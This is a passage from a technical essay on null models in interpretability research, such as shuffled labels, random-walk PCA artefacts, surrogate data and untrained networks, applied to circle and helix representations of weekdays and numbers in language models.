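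One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe could learn only from position. The other shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. To beat the second control, a probe must separate successes from failures at a single position. All 50 main probes beat it, by an average of 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

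### Carrying the idea over to shapes

The equivalent control task for a weekday circle assigns each day a random corner of the heptagon and keeps it there in every sentence. This is the day-level shuffle in step 3 of the permutation test. A linear probe can easily memorise the corners for seven days, even though it may fit random tags for thousands of words poorly. If the test sentences mention days from the training set, the probe scores close to 1 on both the real circle and the control, so selectivity is about zero even for a genuine ring.

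Hewitt and Liang note that accuracy on their control task cannot exceed the share of test words that also appeared in training, apart from lucky guesses on the rest. The permutation test reduces that share to zero by leaving whole days out of training.

### A helix with its numbers out of order

Kantamneni and Tegmark used a shuffle to check whether their helix formula was so flexible that it would fit anything. In GPT-J, they replaced the activation on the first number of an addition problem with the helix's approximation of the activation for another number, and measured how much this raised the score of the answer that the other number would give. At the best layer, the real activation raised that score by 8.34 and the helix approximation raised it by 7.21, averaged over 100 pairs of problems. When they fitted the helix with the numbers in random order, they found that it was "not causally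 relevant".

The choice between shuffling by value and shuffling by prompt makes no difference here. GPT-J processes text from left to right, so its activation on the first number doesn't depend on the number that follows. Each of the 100 numbers therefore has only one distinct activation.

This result is expected from the chance level of the fit. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers reproduces on average 8/99, or about 8%, of the variation in the activations. Its approximation for 12 is therefore close to the average activation over all 100 numbers, and patching it in removes most of the information about which number was in the prompt. The control rules out the possibility that nine functions could fit any hundred activations. It is not evidence for a helix over other curves that follow the numbers in order, because shuffling would remove their advantage too.

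### Shuffled dates and durations

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, applied shuffled labels to several shapes at once. Their method starts from a formula for the distance d between two labels on a proposed shape, such as the straight-line distance between two dates on a circle. It works out where each label would lie, then trains a linear map W from the activations to those positions. The test statistic is the stress on sentences left out of the fit:

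S = Σ (‖W xᵢ − W xⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the activations for two sentences, and both sums run over all pairs. Stress is the mismatch between the distances after the map and the distances on the shape. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher values mean a better fit.

In one of their tasks, the model is given the start date and duration of three people's activities and has to work out whose ends first. The researchers labelled each sentence with its start date and duration, and tested whether the activations formed a flat surface with these as its two directions. In Llama-3.2-3B, −log S was 2.17 with the real labels and 0.47 with randomised ones (stress of 0.11 and 0.63). The gap was slightly larger in the other two models, with 2.59 against 0.51 in Qwen2.5-3B and 2.60 against 0.52 in Gemma 2 2B.

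All three comparisons have a p-value of 0.031, or 1/32, the smallest that a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test can give for five pairs. This fits the five-fold cross-validation described in the paper's appendix on control tasks, in which the researchers divided the sentences into five parts and tested on each in turn. The real labels evidently did better in all five folds. But the folds share most of their training sentences, so they are not five independent trials. The p-value also measures how consistently the real labels did better across folds, not how often a fresh shuffle would match them. Running a hundred shuffles would measure that directly, and given the size of the gap, it would be surprising if any came close.

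The p-value matters less than what the shuffle destroyed. For a task about seasons, the best shape was four clusters, each equally far from the others, so swapping the names of whole seasons would leave its stress unchanged. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, −log S fell from 5.51 to 1.00 after the shuffle. The researchers must therefore have shuffled the labels sentence by sentence, at least for that task and probably for all of them. The duration task uses 38 durations, so most of them recur in many sentences. A model with a separate, unordered direction for each duration might also have scored better than this control. The gap between the real and shuffled scores is strong evidence that the activations contain the durations, but weaker evidence that they lie in order.

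The control values also show that the chance level varies between shapes. The table gives −log S for three tasks with a single label, using each task's best shape.

| Task and best shape | Llama-3.2-3B, real | Llama-3.2-3B, shuffled | Qwen2.5-3B, real | Qwen2.5-3B, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date, circle | 1.93 | 1.00 | 2.93 | 0.86 |
| Time of day, circle | 1.21 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
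| Duration, logarithmic line | 3.00 | 0.51 | 2.60 | 0.52 |

A simple model accounts for most of the difference. Suppose the map scatters the test points at random in a plane, in a round Gaussian cloud whose size minimizes the expected stress. If the labels are spread evenly round a circle, the expected stress is 1 − 2/π, or 0.36, so −log S is 1.01. The same calculation for random points on a line, with evenly spread labels, gives 0.55. A score of 1.0 is therefore at chance level for a circle but well above it for a line, so comparing raw scores between the two shapes is risky.

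The time-of-day circle in Qwen2.5-3B scores only 0.07 higher than its shuffled version. A circle was the best of the seven shapes Tiblias and colleagues tried, but it barely fit the activations they used. They also report that they could not recover a well-organised shape for this task from the prompt's last token, although the activations on the token for the time itself formed a clear circle.

### When scrambling makes the test too easy

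Shuffling is riskier for tokens in a conversation, which come in sequence, than for dates and durations, which come from separate sentences and can be shuffled without disturbing anything else. Suppose an analyst suspects that a chatbot represents turn-taking as a ring, going round once for each user message and reply. The analyst gives every token a position in that cycle, searches the principal components for the pair that best traces a ring, then shuffles the activations and repeats the search. Repeating the search corrects for the choice of plane. If the shuffled data yield no ring, the result looks convincing.

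But scrambling also destroys the similarity between neighbouring tokens, which share most of their context. That similarity can produce waves without any turn-taking. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) analyses a random walk, a path in which every step goes in a random direction. In many dimensions, the path's position on principal component k after t of n steps is proportional to

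cos(πkt/n)

The first component is half a cosine wave, the second is a full wave, and so on. A simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely. Plotting any two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that oscillates at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. The first two components form an arch, because cos 2θ = 2 cos² θ − 1 is a parabola in cos θ.

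These waves hold much of the variance. *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017) shows that the first component of an infinite-dimensional random walk holds at least 6/π² of the variance, or about 60%. For a long walk, the kth component's share is proportional to 1/k², so the second component adds about 15%. The arch formed by the first two components therefore accounts for about three quarters of the walk's variance.

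Tiblias and colleagues list a U-shaped curve for the years of the 20th century among the structures earlier researchers found in language models. PCA would also produce a U if each year's activation were the previous year's plus a random step. That U would still contain real information, since shuffled years would not produce it. But it would show only that nearby years have similar activations, and the bend would come from PCA.

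The same effect appears in research on training. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applied PCA to the changing behaviour of small transformers and warns that apparent turning points can be Lissajous curves. It treated one such trend as meaningful only because the models' loss on unfamiliar kinds of data showed it too. In neuroscience, Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss Shinn's work on this problem in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* and warn that intuitive, simple-looking PCA results can mislead.

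A turn-taking ring needs two waves of about the same period, a quarter of a cycle apart. The components of a single random walk do not provide that exactly, but smooth activations contain waves of many periods, and a search through many components and layers may find a pair that comes close. Scrambled activations contain no such waves, so the real data can score higher than the scrambled data just because they are smooth.

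### Nulls that keep the sequence smooth

A circular shift slides the turn labels along the conversation by a random number of tokens and moves the labels that fall off the end to the beginning. The activations stay as smooth as before and the labels still form complete turns, so only the alignment between them changes. The method needs rounds of conversation that vary in length. If every round had the same length, a shift would add a constant to each token's position in the cycle, which only rotates the ring. A circle fit does not depend on rotation, so every shifted version would score as well as the real one. Pairing the activations from one conversation with the turn labels from another is a useful alternative when many conversations are available.

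Block shuffling cuts the activations into blocks and rearranges them, which keeps the smoothness within each block. The blocks have to be longer than the distance over which activations resemble one another, or the null is again too easy to beat. They also have to be much shorter than a full round, or they preserve much of the turn structure. If activations stay similar for hundreds of tokens and a round lasts about as long, no block length will satisfy both conditions.

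In phase randomisation, the analyst applies a Fourier transform to each component, keeps the strength of every wave, gives each one a random starting point and converts the result back into a sequence. The new sequence is as smooth as the original. A real turn-taking wave also keeps its strength, so a test that measures only strength at the turn frequency cannot distinguish the real data from the null data. The statistic has to measure whether the wave lines up with the actual turns.

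When two components form a ring, adding the same random phase to both preserves their quarter-cycle offset and hence the ring, so this method suits a test of alignment with the turns. Adding independent phases breaks up the ring, along with any other relationship between the components, so this method can test for the ring itself.

Random walks can also serve as null data. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) studies the compression of text into learned vectors, whose paths during compression seemed to occupy surprisingly few dimensions. The study built random walks from each path's own step lengths, in shuffled order and with random directions, and counted the components needed to hold 99% of the variance. In models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, the real paths needed 82% to 89% as many components as the random walks, so most of the apparent simplicity would arise from any accumulation of steps.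 In Llama-3.1-8B, the real paths needed more components than the random walks, 82.8 against 51.3. The choice of null mattered, because comparing the paths with random steps that were not added up would have made every path look remarkably simple.

### Surrogate data with matched covariance

Neuroscientists have developed a more general version of this approach for recordings from many neurons. In motor cortex, the combined activity of neurons often appears to rotate during a movement. But each neuron's activity changes smoothly over time, and many neurons behave alike, which might be enough to produce the rotations. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech in people with paralysis* describes the "neural population control" that Elsayed and Cunningham developed to test this. The control generates surrogate data, artificial recordings that match the means and correlations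 of the real ones across times, neurons and experimental conditions. If the rotations depend on more than these means and correlations, they should be stronger in the real recordings than in the surrogates.

*Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* gives the mathematics. The recordings form a three-way table Z, with an entry for each time t, neuron k and condition c. After subtracting the means, the covariance between times i and j is

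Σᵀᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σ꜀ Zᵢₖ꜀ Zⱼₖ꜀

and the covariances between neurons and between conditions have the same form. The method, called tensor maximum entropy, then finds the most random distribution whose average means and covariances match the real ones. "Most random" means having the largest entropy, −∫ P(S) log P(S) dS, where P(S) is the probability density of a surrogate table S. Each draw from the distribution is one surrogate data set.

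The auditory study used three types of surrogate data. The first matched the real data's covariance across times only, the second across times and neurons, and the third across times, neurons and conditions. If a structure is stronger in the real data than in the first type but not the second, correlations between neurons could explain it. Comparing the data with each type therefore helps to locate a structure's source as well as to test it.

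*Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* tested for rotations against 1,000 surrogate data sets. The rotations in the neurons were significant, but not when the researchers kept only as many neurons as they had signals from muscles or limb movements. Because these neurons came from the same recordings, a nonsignificant result can reflect too few signals rather than a lack of structure. The researchers therefore compared the muscle and movement signals with equally small samples of neurons instead of relying on the significance test.

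To use the method on a weekday ring, an analyst has to decide which covariances the surrogates should keep. The days could take the place of times, and the activation's coordinates could take the place of neurons. Matching the covariance between days would be a mistake, because that 7 × 7 table determines the distance between every pair of centroids:

(distance between i and j)² = Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ − 2Gᵢⱼ

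where G is the table of sums of products between the days' coordinates. Surrogates that match G contain almost the same ring as the real data, so even a perfect ring could not stand out.

Surrogates that match only the covariance between coordinates are more useful. Their centroids spread out most in the same directions as the real ones, but their positions within those directions are random. A real weekday ring can score higher than these surrogates because its points are in calendar order, and also because they lie at an even distance from the centre. Shuffling labels cannot test the second property because it leaves every point in place. It also would not change a score that ignores labels, such as the separability index that Engels and colleagues used, so these surrogates are the better null for such scores.

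## Untrained and partly randomised networks

Shuffling the labels can show that the days are in calendar order, but not that training caused that order. To test whether it did, the analyst replaces the learned weights with random numbers, keeps the architecture, tokenizer and prompts the same, and repeats the whole analysis, including any search over layers and planes. Each random copy of the network gives one null score, and the analyst computes a p-value from B copies with the same formula used for B shuffles.

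An untrained copy of a model can be a stricter control than random points because it still processes the text. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) used language models to predict brain scans of people reading sentences. The paper describes the untrained copies as a reference but "not a chance level". On one set of sentences, the predictions from untrained copies of GPT-2 had an average correlation of 0.064 with the real brain responses. Copies trained on computer code reached 0.069, and copies trained on simple English stories reached 0.122. Because the code models scored only 0.005 higher than the untrained copies, training on code seems to have taught them almost nothing relevant to the brain's response to language, even though their correlation was above zero.

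The same study shows why a handful of copies is too few. All five story-trained models beat all three untrained ones, which gives p = 0.036 in a rank test. But three copies give only a rough estimate of how much untrained scores vary. The study's main test relies on that estimate and corrects for twelve comparisons, and there the difference was not significant (p = 0.145).

### What to randomise

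A transformer first looks up each token's embedding, a learned vector, and then passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. An analyst can randomise the whole network or only part of it, depending on what they want to test.

| Null | What it keeps | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture, tokenizer, prompts | Did training produce the shape? |
| Blocks random | The above, plus the learned embeddings | Do the blocks add anything to the embeddings? |
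| One block reset | All weights outside that block | Does the shape depend on that block? |
| Early checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | When did the shape appear? |
| Random rotation | Weights, and all distances between activations | Does the result depend on particular coordinates? |

The scale of a random network's weights can change the result, so describing a control only as "a random network" is not enough. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared two kinds of untrained network. The first was the published checkpoint of each Pythia model from before training. For the second, they drew new weights from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix. The second kind resembled the trained models more closely on several measures, which the team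 suspects is due to the size of the weights. This is plausible because the size of a block's output determines how much of the original token vector is still visible in later layers.

Resetting one block is the hardest variant to interpret. A ring can survive because the residual stream carries it past the block, even if the block normally strengthens it. It can also disappear because the later blocks receive input unlike any in their training. Parra found a similar problem when transplanting all twelve blocks of a story-trained model onto the embeddings of code-trained models. At the ninth block, numbered from zero, the brain scores stayed near 0.07 for three of the four code models and fell to −0.01 for the fourth, against 0.114 in the donor. When Parra transplanted the donor's embeddings too, four blocks were enough to reach the donor's score. The twelve blocks had kept everything they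 learned, but scored poorly because the code models' embeddings gave them unfamiliar input.

### Why a random rotation is no null for a shape

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations among its recommended nulls, partly because they are so cheap. The analyst can rotate saved activations without running the network again. For circles and helices, however, a rotation changes nothing. Let X hold the activations as rows and let Q be a rotation, so that QQᵀ is the identity. Then

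(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = X QQᵀ Xᵀ = X Xᵀ

The table X Xᵀ determines every distance between the points. A rotation therefore preserves the shortest tour through the seven days, the share of variance on each principal component, and the R² of a circle or helix fitted to the activations. The strength of a wave with a given period is a squared length, so it stays the same too. A linear probe refitted to the rotated activations undoes the rotation and makes the same predictions for held-out days, and the linear map behind the stress score of Tiblias and colleagues can do the same. Every null run ties with the real one, so

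p = (1 + B) / (B + 1) = 1

for a perfect ring and for pure noise alike.

Rotating the activations is a useful control when the analysis is not refitted to the rotated data. It can test claims that individual neurons track the days, or that a plane fixed in advance contains the ring, because it destroys the claimed structure but preserves the overall geometry.

### What an untrained network already contains

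An untrained network gives each token its own random vector, and its random blocks do not erase the differences between these vectors. Multiplying by a suitably scaled random d × d matrix typically changes squared distances by a fraction of only √(2/d), or about 2% when d = 4,096. A probe can therefore still distinguish Monday from Tuesday many layers later. If each day name is a single token, the seven days are nearly equidistant, and the chance levels for random points apply.

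The tokenizer can give an untrained network's activations real structure. In an untrained model that splits numbers into single digits, the last tokens of 7, 17 and 27 all start from the same random vector, so the last-token embeddings repeat exactly every ten numbers. If the vectors for the ten digits are equidistant, this pattern has nine independent components of equal size. The helix formula of Kantamneni and Tegmark, with its periods of 2, 5 and 10, captures five of them. For the numbers 0 to 99 it would explain about 5/9 of the variation, or 56%, compared with the 8% expected when every number has its own random vector. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers that were single tokens, so this effect does not explain their helix, but it could easily explain one found in a model that splits numbers into digits.

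Position encodings can supply actual circles. A transformer needs some way to represent word order, and the original design added a fixed list of waves to each token's embedding:

p(t) = [sin(ω₁t), cos(ω₁t), sin(ω₂t), cos(ω₂t), …]

where t is the token's position in the text. Each pair traces a perfect circle as t increases. The fastest pair completes a turn in about 6.3 tokens and the slowest needs nearly 63,000. Over a text of 1,000 tokens the slowest pair covers less than 2% of a turn, which is almost a straight line, so plotting it with a faster pair gives a helix. All of this is present before training starts.

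Such a circle can be mistaken for a weekday ring if position and label are correlated. Suppose the prompt lists the days in order, "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" and so on, with one token for each day and each comma. The days are then two tokens apart, and a wave with a period of 14 tokens puts them on a heptagon in calendar order. The original transformer, with 512 numbers per activation, has a wave whose period is within about 2% of that. An untrained network would show the ring, blurred somewhat by the random vectors of the day names. The same problem could affect the hypothetical turn-taking ring in a chatbot if the rounds of conversation are all about the same length.

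Most recent models, including Pythia, Llama and Mistral, use rotary encodings instead. Inside the attention step, these rotate the vectors that tokens use to find one another, by an angle proportional to position:

(x, y) → (x cos ωt − y sin ωt, x sin ωt + y cos ωt)

Rotary position encodings rotate query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, so the same vector at successive positions traces a circle even in an untrained network. This rotation does not add a wave to the residual stream, where researchers have reported the weekday ring. GPT-2 and BERT use learned position vectors, which start out random and contain no circles until training creates them. Prompts such as "On Monday, she missed her train" also put every day at the same position. Position encodings are therefore an unlikely source of the published weekday rings, but they are a serious rival explanation for any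 shape that follows the order of tokens in a text.

### Probes on random copies of BERT and Pythia

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three probing experiments, on sentiment, grammar and geography, each with 100 random copies of the network. Only the geography experiment is closely related to shapes, because its probe has to recover a map.

For sentiment, the study averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews, trained a linear probe at every layer to tell positive sentences from negative ones, and scored the probes by ten-fold cross-validation. It then did the same for 100 copies of BERT with new random weights. The trained model did not significantly beat the random copies at any layer. At the usual threshold of 0.05, this means at least five of the 100 copies did as well as the trained model at each layer.

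BERT may still represent sentiment despite this result. A review that contains "terrible" is probably negative, and an average of random word vectors still reveals which words were in the sentence. Word identity alone therefore predicts sentiment well enough that a better representation could improve the score only slightly. The trained model's advantage over the random copies also grew towards the later layers, which would be odd if training had contributed nothing. A fairer test would use sentences whose sentiment depends on how the words combine, such as "not terrible at all".

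The second experiment trained probes to predict the part of speech of each token in 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers. Only those layers significantly outperformed the random copies, and their margin over the copies was much smaller than their margin over a baseline that always predicts the most common tag. The other layers again contain the information, but the random copies contain much of it too because they preserve word identity, the shortcut that Hewitt and Liang's control task exposed.

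With only 100 copies, no layer's p-value could be low enough to stay significant after the simplest correction for testing BERT's 12 layers, so the parts-of-speech result is best interpreted one layer at a time.

The third experiment used linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations, averaged over the tokens of each place name. This time the 100 null networks kept the learned embeddings and had random weights only in the blocks. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above random guessing. In the null networks, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained blocks preserved the location information better, and in the final layers the trained model's R² was about 25 standard deviations above that of the null networks.

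So most of what a probe could read from the random network's last layer was already in the embeddings, and random processing degraded that information only slowly. Someone who compared the last layer only with guessing would have credited the whole map to the blocks. The trained blocks' advantage of 25 standard deviations is very unlikely to be an accident, but that figure does not measure the advantage's absolute size. Copies that share their embeddings tend to score alike, which makes the standard deviation small. If it were 0.004, for example, 25 standard deviations would be a gap of 0.10 in R².

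This null also cannot show where the 0.45 at the embedding layer came from, because the trained model and all 100 copies have identical embeddings. Randomising the embeddings as well would show how much of the map in that layer came from training.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), so it matters what SAEs find in a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues trained them on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they compared five versions:

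- the trained network
- a network with all weights redrawn at random
- a network with everything redrawn except the embeddings and the output matrix
- the saved starting point of training
- a control in which the trained network received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word had no consistent vector

They then measured how easy each SAE was to interpret. A language model read examples of text that activated one of the SAE's directions and wrote an explanation of what the direction responds to. It then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that had activated the direction. The score is the chance that it rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. They scored 100 directions per SAE.

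For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random networks overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The random networks were also closer to the trained one than to the control on standard measures of how well the SAE reconstructs activations. At the smallest model size, the random networks scored lower than the trained one, which agrees with earlier work on one-layer transformers. The gap narrowed as models grew.

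In layer 12 of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one direction responded to the word "trainers", with top examples including coaches at a tennis club, medical simulators and running shoes. The direction was very easy to describe but had nothing to do with meaning, a distinction the scores did not measure. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each direction's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained network had directions that responded to many different tokens and still matched their explanations well.

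Heap and colleagues show that one popular score cannot distinguish learned features from token identity, whereas a second measurement on the same networks can. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained transformers. Their result shows why failing to beat this null does not prove that structure is absent, because the statistic may be unable to detect it.

In 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. In one version, they started the SAE's directions at random and kept them close to their starting values during training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The best results from the frozen or partly frozen baselines came close to those of fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out known concepts with a few directions, and 0.73 against 0.72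 for targeted edits to the model. In artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four SAE designs reconstructed 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that interpretability scores vary more with choices such as the evaluation texts and the explaining model than with the SAE. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes shortcuts in the evaluation data that can inflate the scores. These follow-ups make the scores look even less reliable than Heap and colleagues' experiment did.

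This matters less for the weekday circle, because Engels and colleagues relied on the shapes formed by groups of similar SAE directions, not on these scores. An SAE trained on a fully random network would probably learn a "Monday" direction and a "Tuesday" direction, but the two would be almost at right angles, and so too dissimilar to be grouped together. If the network kept its learned embeddings, the days might well be similar enough to form a group and even a ring. Repeating the search on networks with learned embeddings and random blocks would show how much of the circle comes from the embeddings.

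### The missing test for weekdays, months and numbers

No published study seems to have compared the weekday circle, the month circle or the number helix in a large language model with activations from untrained copies of the same model, although a comparison in an appendix would be easy to miss. This is surprising, because the test needs no training and uses short prompts.

Fully random copies should behave like random points, with about a third of the variance on a weekday circle, so a ring that holds 60% should beat nearly all of them. Copies that keep their trained embeddings are a much tougher comparison. If the embeddings already contain a ring, random blocks will pass most of it on, just as they passed on most of the map in Pythia-160m. The same ring at layer 10 could then beat every fully random copy but none of the copies with trained embeddings. This would mean that training produced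 the ring but the blocks added nothing measurable to it.

The nearest evidence comes from studies that follow number representations through training. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter transformer on web text and tracked the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. The waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 grew smoothly, as did the accuracy of probes for a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. Random embeddings have an almost flat spectrum. With 1,024 dimensions per embedding, the strength for most periods varies by only about 3% around the average, so any peak visible in a plot would exceed what an untrained network produces. The untrained network is therefore a weak null for these peaks, and their gradual growth is more informative than a comparison with the starting point.

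In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), models trained on addition from scratch were less accurate than pretrained ones, and giving them the pretrained number embeddings fixed this. The embeddings therefore carry much of what pretraining contributes to addition, which is another reason to run a null model that keeps the trained embeddings and randomises the other weights.

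*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) compares a toy network before and after it learns modular arithmetic. A Fourier transform can write any set of embeddings as a sum of ellipses, one for each frequency, so even the untrained network has them. During training, the ellipses became circles, with axes of equal length at right angles, in planes at right angles to one another. The roundness of the loops therefore distinguished the trained network from the untrained one, though their presence alone would not have.

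Tiblias and colleagues compared shapes before and after the training that turns a language model into an assistant. For most tasks and models, the best-fitting shape was the same in both versions, so most of the shapes do not depend on assistant training. But the base models had already been trained on vast amounts of text, so this comparison cannot replace one with an untrained copy.

A shape may score much higher in a trained model than in untrained copies without the model using it. Training changes every weight, and much of the resulting structure in the activations may play no part in a given task. Feucht and colleagues are confident that the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that compute ordinary sums also compute "three days after Friday", although they could not work out exactly which number the model assigns to each day. A weekday circle in that model could score higher than those in a thousand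 random copies even if the model does the sum elsewhere. To test whether the model uses the circle, researchers have to change the circle and check whether the answer changes. These experiments also need random controls, because causal methods can produce explanations even for random networks.

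## Geometry that comes from the text rather than the model

Blocks with random weights can preserve a ring that is already in the trained embeddings, and those embeddings may contain little more than a summary of how often words appear near each other. To test this, an analyst looks for the same shape in a representation built from the text without a large model.

The simplest baseline is a list of how often each word occurs. A co-occurrence table adds how often each pair of words appears close together. Word embeddings such as word2vec, GloVe and FastText compress that information into vectors. The analyst can also remove one kind of information from the text and train a new model on the result. Each baseline keeps a different amount of information from the text, so the simplest one that still shows the shape indicates how little information is needed to produce it.

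### Spikes in raw number frequencies

Number representations are the best-studied case. Let e(n) be the embedding of the number n, for n from 0 to N − 1. The Fourier transform at frequency ν is

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σₙ e(n) exp(−2πiνn)

and a spike at period T is a value of ‖F(1/T)‖² that stands out above the neighbouring frequencies. Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 look like evidence that a model has learned about even numbers and last digits.

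Fu and colleagues found these spikes in every pretrained system they examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures such as Mamba, and the word embeddings GloVe and FastText. The spikes also appear when a number's "embedding" is just a count of its occurrences in the training text.

Much of this could come from writers' preference for round numbers, which makes the counts of numbers in text jump at 10, 20, 30 and so on. A sequence that equals 1 at every multiple of ten and 0 elsewhere has equally strong waves at periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 therefore need not reflect three separate facts about numbers.

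### Why a spike does not reveal the last digit

Fu and colleagues then asked whether a linear probe could read n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T, from the embedding. They trained models of roughly 300 million parameters or fewer on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, probed the embeddings of 0 to 999 and scored the probes on numbers left out of the fit. Their measure was Cohen's κ, which for equally common classes is

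κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. The transformer scored 96 at T = 2 and 85 at T = 10. Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design, scored 95 and 78. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, stayed at chance, although it had more power at period 10 than the transformer. The raw frequencies also stayed at chance.

Their Theorem 1 explains how this can happen. Suppose T divides N, and group the numbers by remainder. Let μᵣ be the mean embedding of the numbers with remainder r, and μ the mean of all the embeddings. The between-class scatter measures how far apart the group means are, and the within-class scatter measures how widely numbers spread around their own group's mean:

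S_B = (1/T) Σᵣ (μᵣ − μ)(μᵣ − μ)ᵀ

S_W = (1/N) Σᵣ Σₙ (e(n) − μᵣ)(e(n) − μᵣ)ᵀ, where n runs over the numbers with remainder r

Let Φ_T be the total Fourier power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T − 1)/T. Then

trace(S_B) = Φ_T / N

so the power at these frequencies measures the spread of the group means and nothing else. The theorem has two parts. If Φ_T is zero, all the group means coincide and a linear probe cannot beat chance. But Φ_T can be as large as one likes while the best linear classifier is barely better than guessing.

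The first part is slightly too strong. If one group has the values −1, −1 and 2 and the other has 1, 1 and −2, both means are zero, but a cut at zero still classifies four of the six points correctly. A fitted logistic probe, the kind Fu and colleagues used, would not find that cut, because its best fit gives the embedding zero weight when the groups have equal means and equal sizes.

For the second part, give each number from 0 to 99 a single coordinate:

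e(n) = last digit + B × tens digit

This is a small version of the construction in the proof. B changes only the within-class scatter. The last digit sets the between-class scatter, which is 8.25 for every B, and Φ₁₀ is always 825.

| B | Position of 34 | S_W | Power at period 10, relative to its neighbours | Best linear accuracy for the last digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 0.0825 | about 10,000 times | 100% |
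| 1 | 7 | 8.25 | about 100 times | 19% |
| 10 | 34 | 825 | no peak | 19% |

With B = 0.1, the numbers ending in 4 lie between 4.0 and 4.9, separate from all the others. With B = 1, the coordinate is the sum of the digits. The spike is still very tall, but 34, 43 and 70 all have the coordinate 7, so no classifier can tell them apart. With B = 10, the coordinate is the number itself. Φ₁₀ has not changed, but the neighbouring frequencies are now about as strong, so a plot would show no spike. The published proof uses values of B near or above 10. The digit sum shows that the conclusion also holds when the spike is tall, and a classifier using it becomes less accurate as more blocks of ten are added, falling towards 10%.

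In a high-dimensional space, the groups may differ along the same directions in which their members vary most. Fu and colleagues found that the largest ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any single direction was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. The LSTM's within-class variance was also 8,569 times as large in its widest direction as in its narrowest. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer, cut that figure to 1,048 and raised κ to 85 at T = 2 and 39 at T = 10.

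### Training on altered text

Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer under a series of restrictions to learn which part of the text produces the readable digits. In some runs they rewrote the numbers in the text, and in others they kept the text unchanged but limited which tokens the model could combine.

| Training condition | What it removes | κ at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Nothing | 85.4 |
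| At most eight numbers per segment | Some interaction between numbers | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | Longer context | 72.0 |
| One number per segment | All interaction between numbers | 45.0 |
| Windows of two tokens | All but the adjacent token | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped in from other documents | The link between numbers and surrounding words | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn at random | Everything except how common each number is | about 0 |

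The last condition is close to an ideal null model for a spike. It keeps the architecture, the training procedure and the frequency of every number, but removes everything else a model could learn about numbers from the text. The spectrum hardly changed. So a spike at period 2, 5 or 10 is not evidence that a model has learned anything about a number beyond how common it is. A plausible reason is that these models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score possible next tokens, so an embedding has to reflect how often its token occurs.

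The probe scores are harder to explain by the text alone. Word2vec, trained on the same text, reached 29.3 at T = 10, and a factorised co-occurrence table reached 27.1. The transformer scored higher even with one number per segment, so it extracted information that these simpler methods missed. Eight pretrained models, with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, all scored above 98 for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. The largest, DeepSeek-V3, also scored 84 for division by 7, where the frequent use of round numbers in text gives no obvious help.

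Such geometry can also come from the training task. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition. When the tokenizer split long numbers into groups of three digits, the models learned remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. Each output token is then a sum modulo 1,000, possibly with a carry, so modular structure helps with the task. When every operand and answer was a single token, the spectrum depended on the optimiser and the random seed, and the probes stayed near chance. Addition in base 15 produced readable remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15.

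Fine-tuning gives some evidence that the difference matters in practice. The model trained on unaltered text learned six- and nine-digit addition faster than the one trained on redrawn numbers. But redrawing the numbers also removed everything else the text could teach about them, so the experiment cannot show that the geometry alone caused the faster learning.

### The spike that vanished at 361

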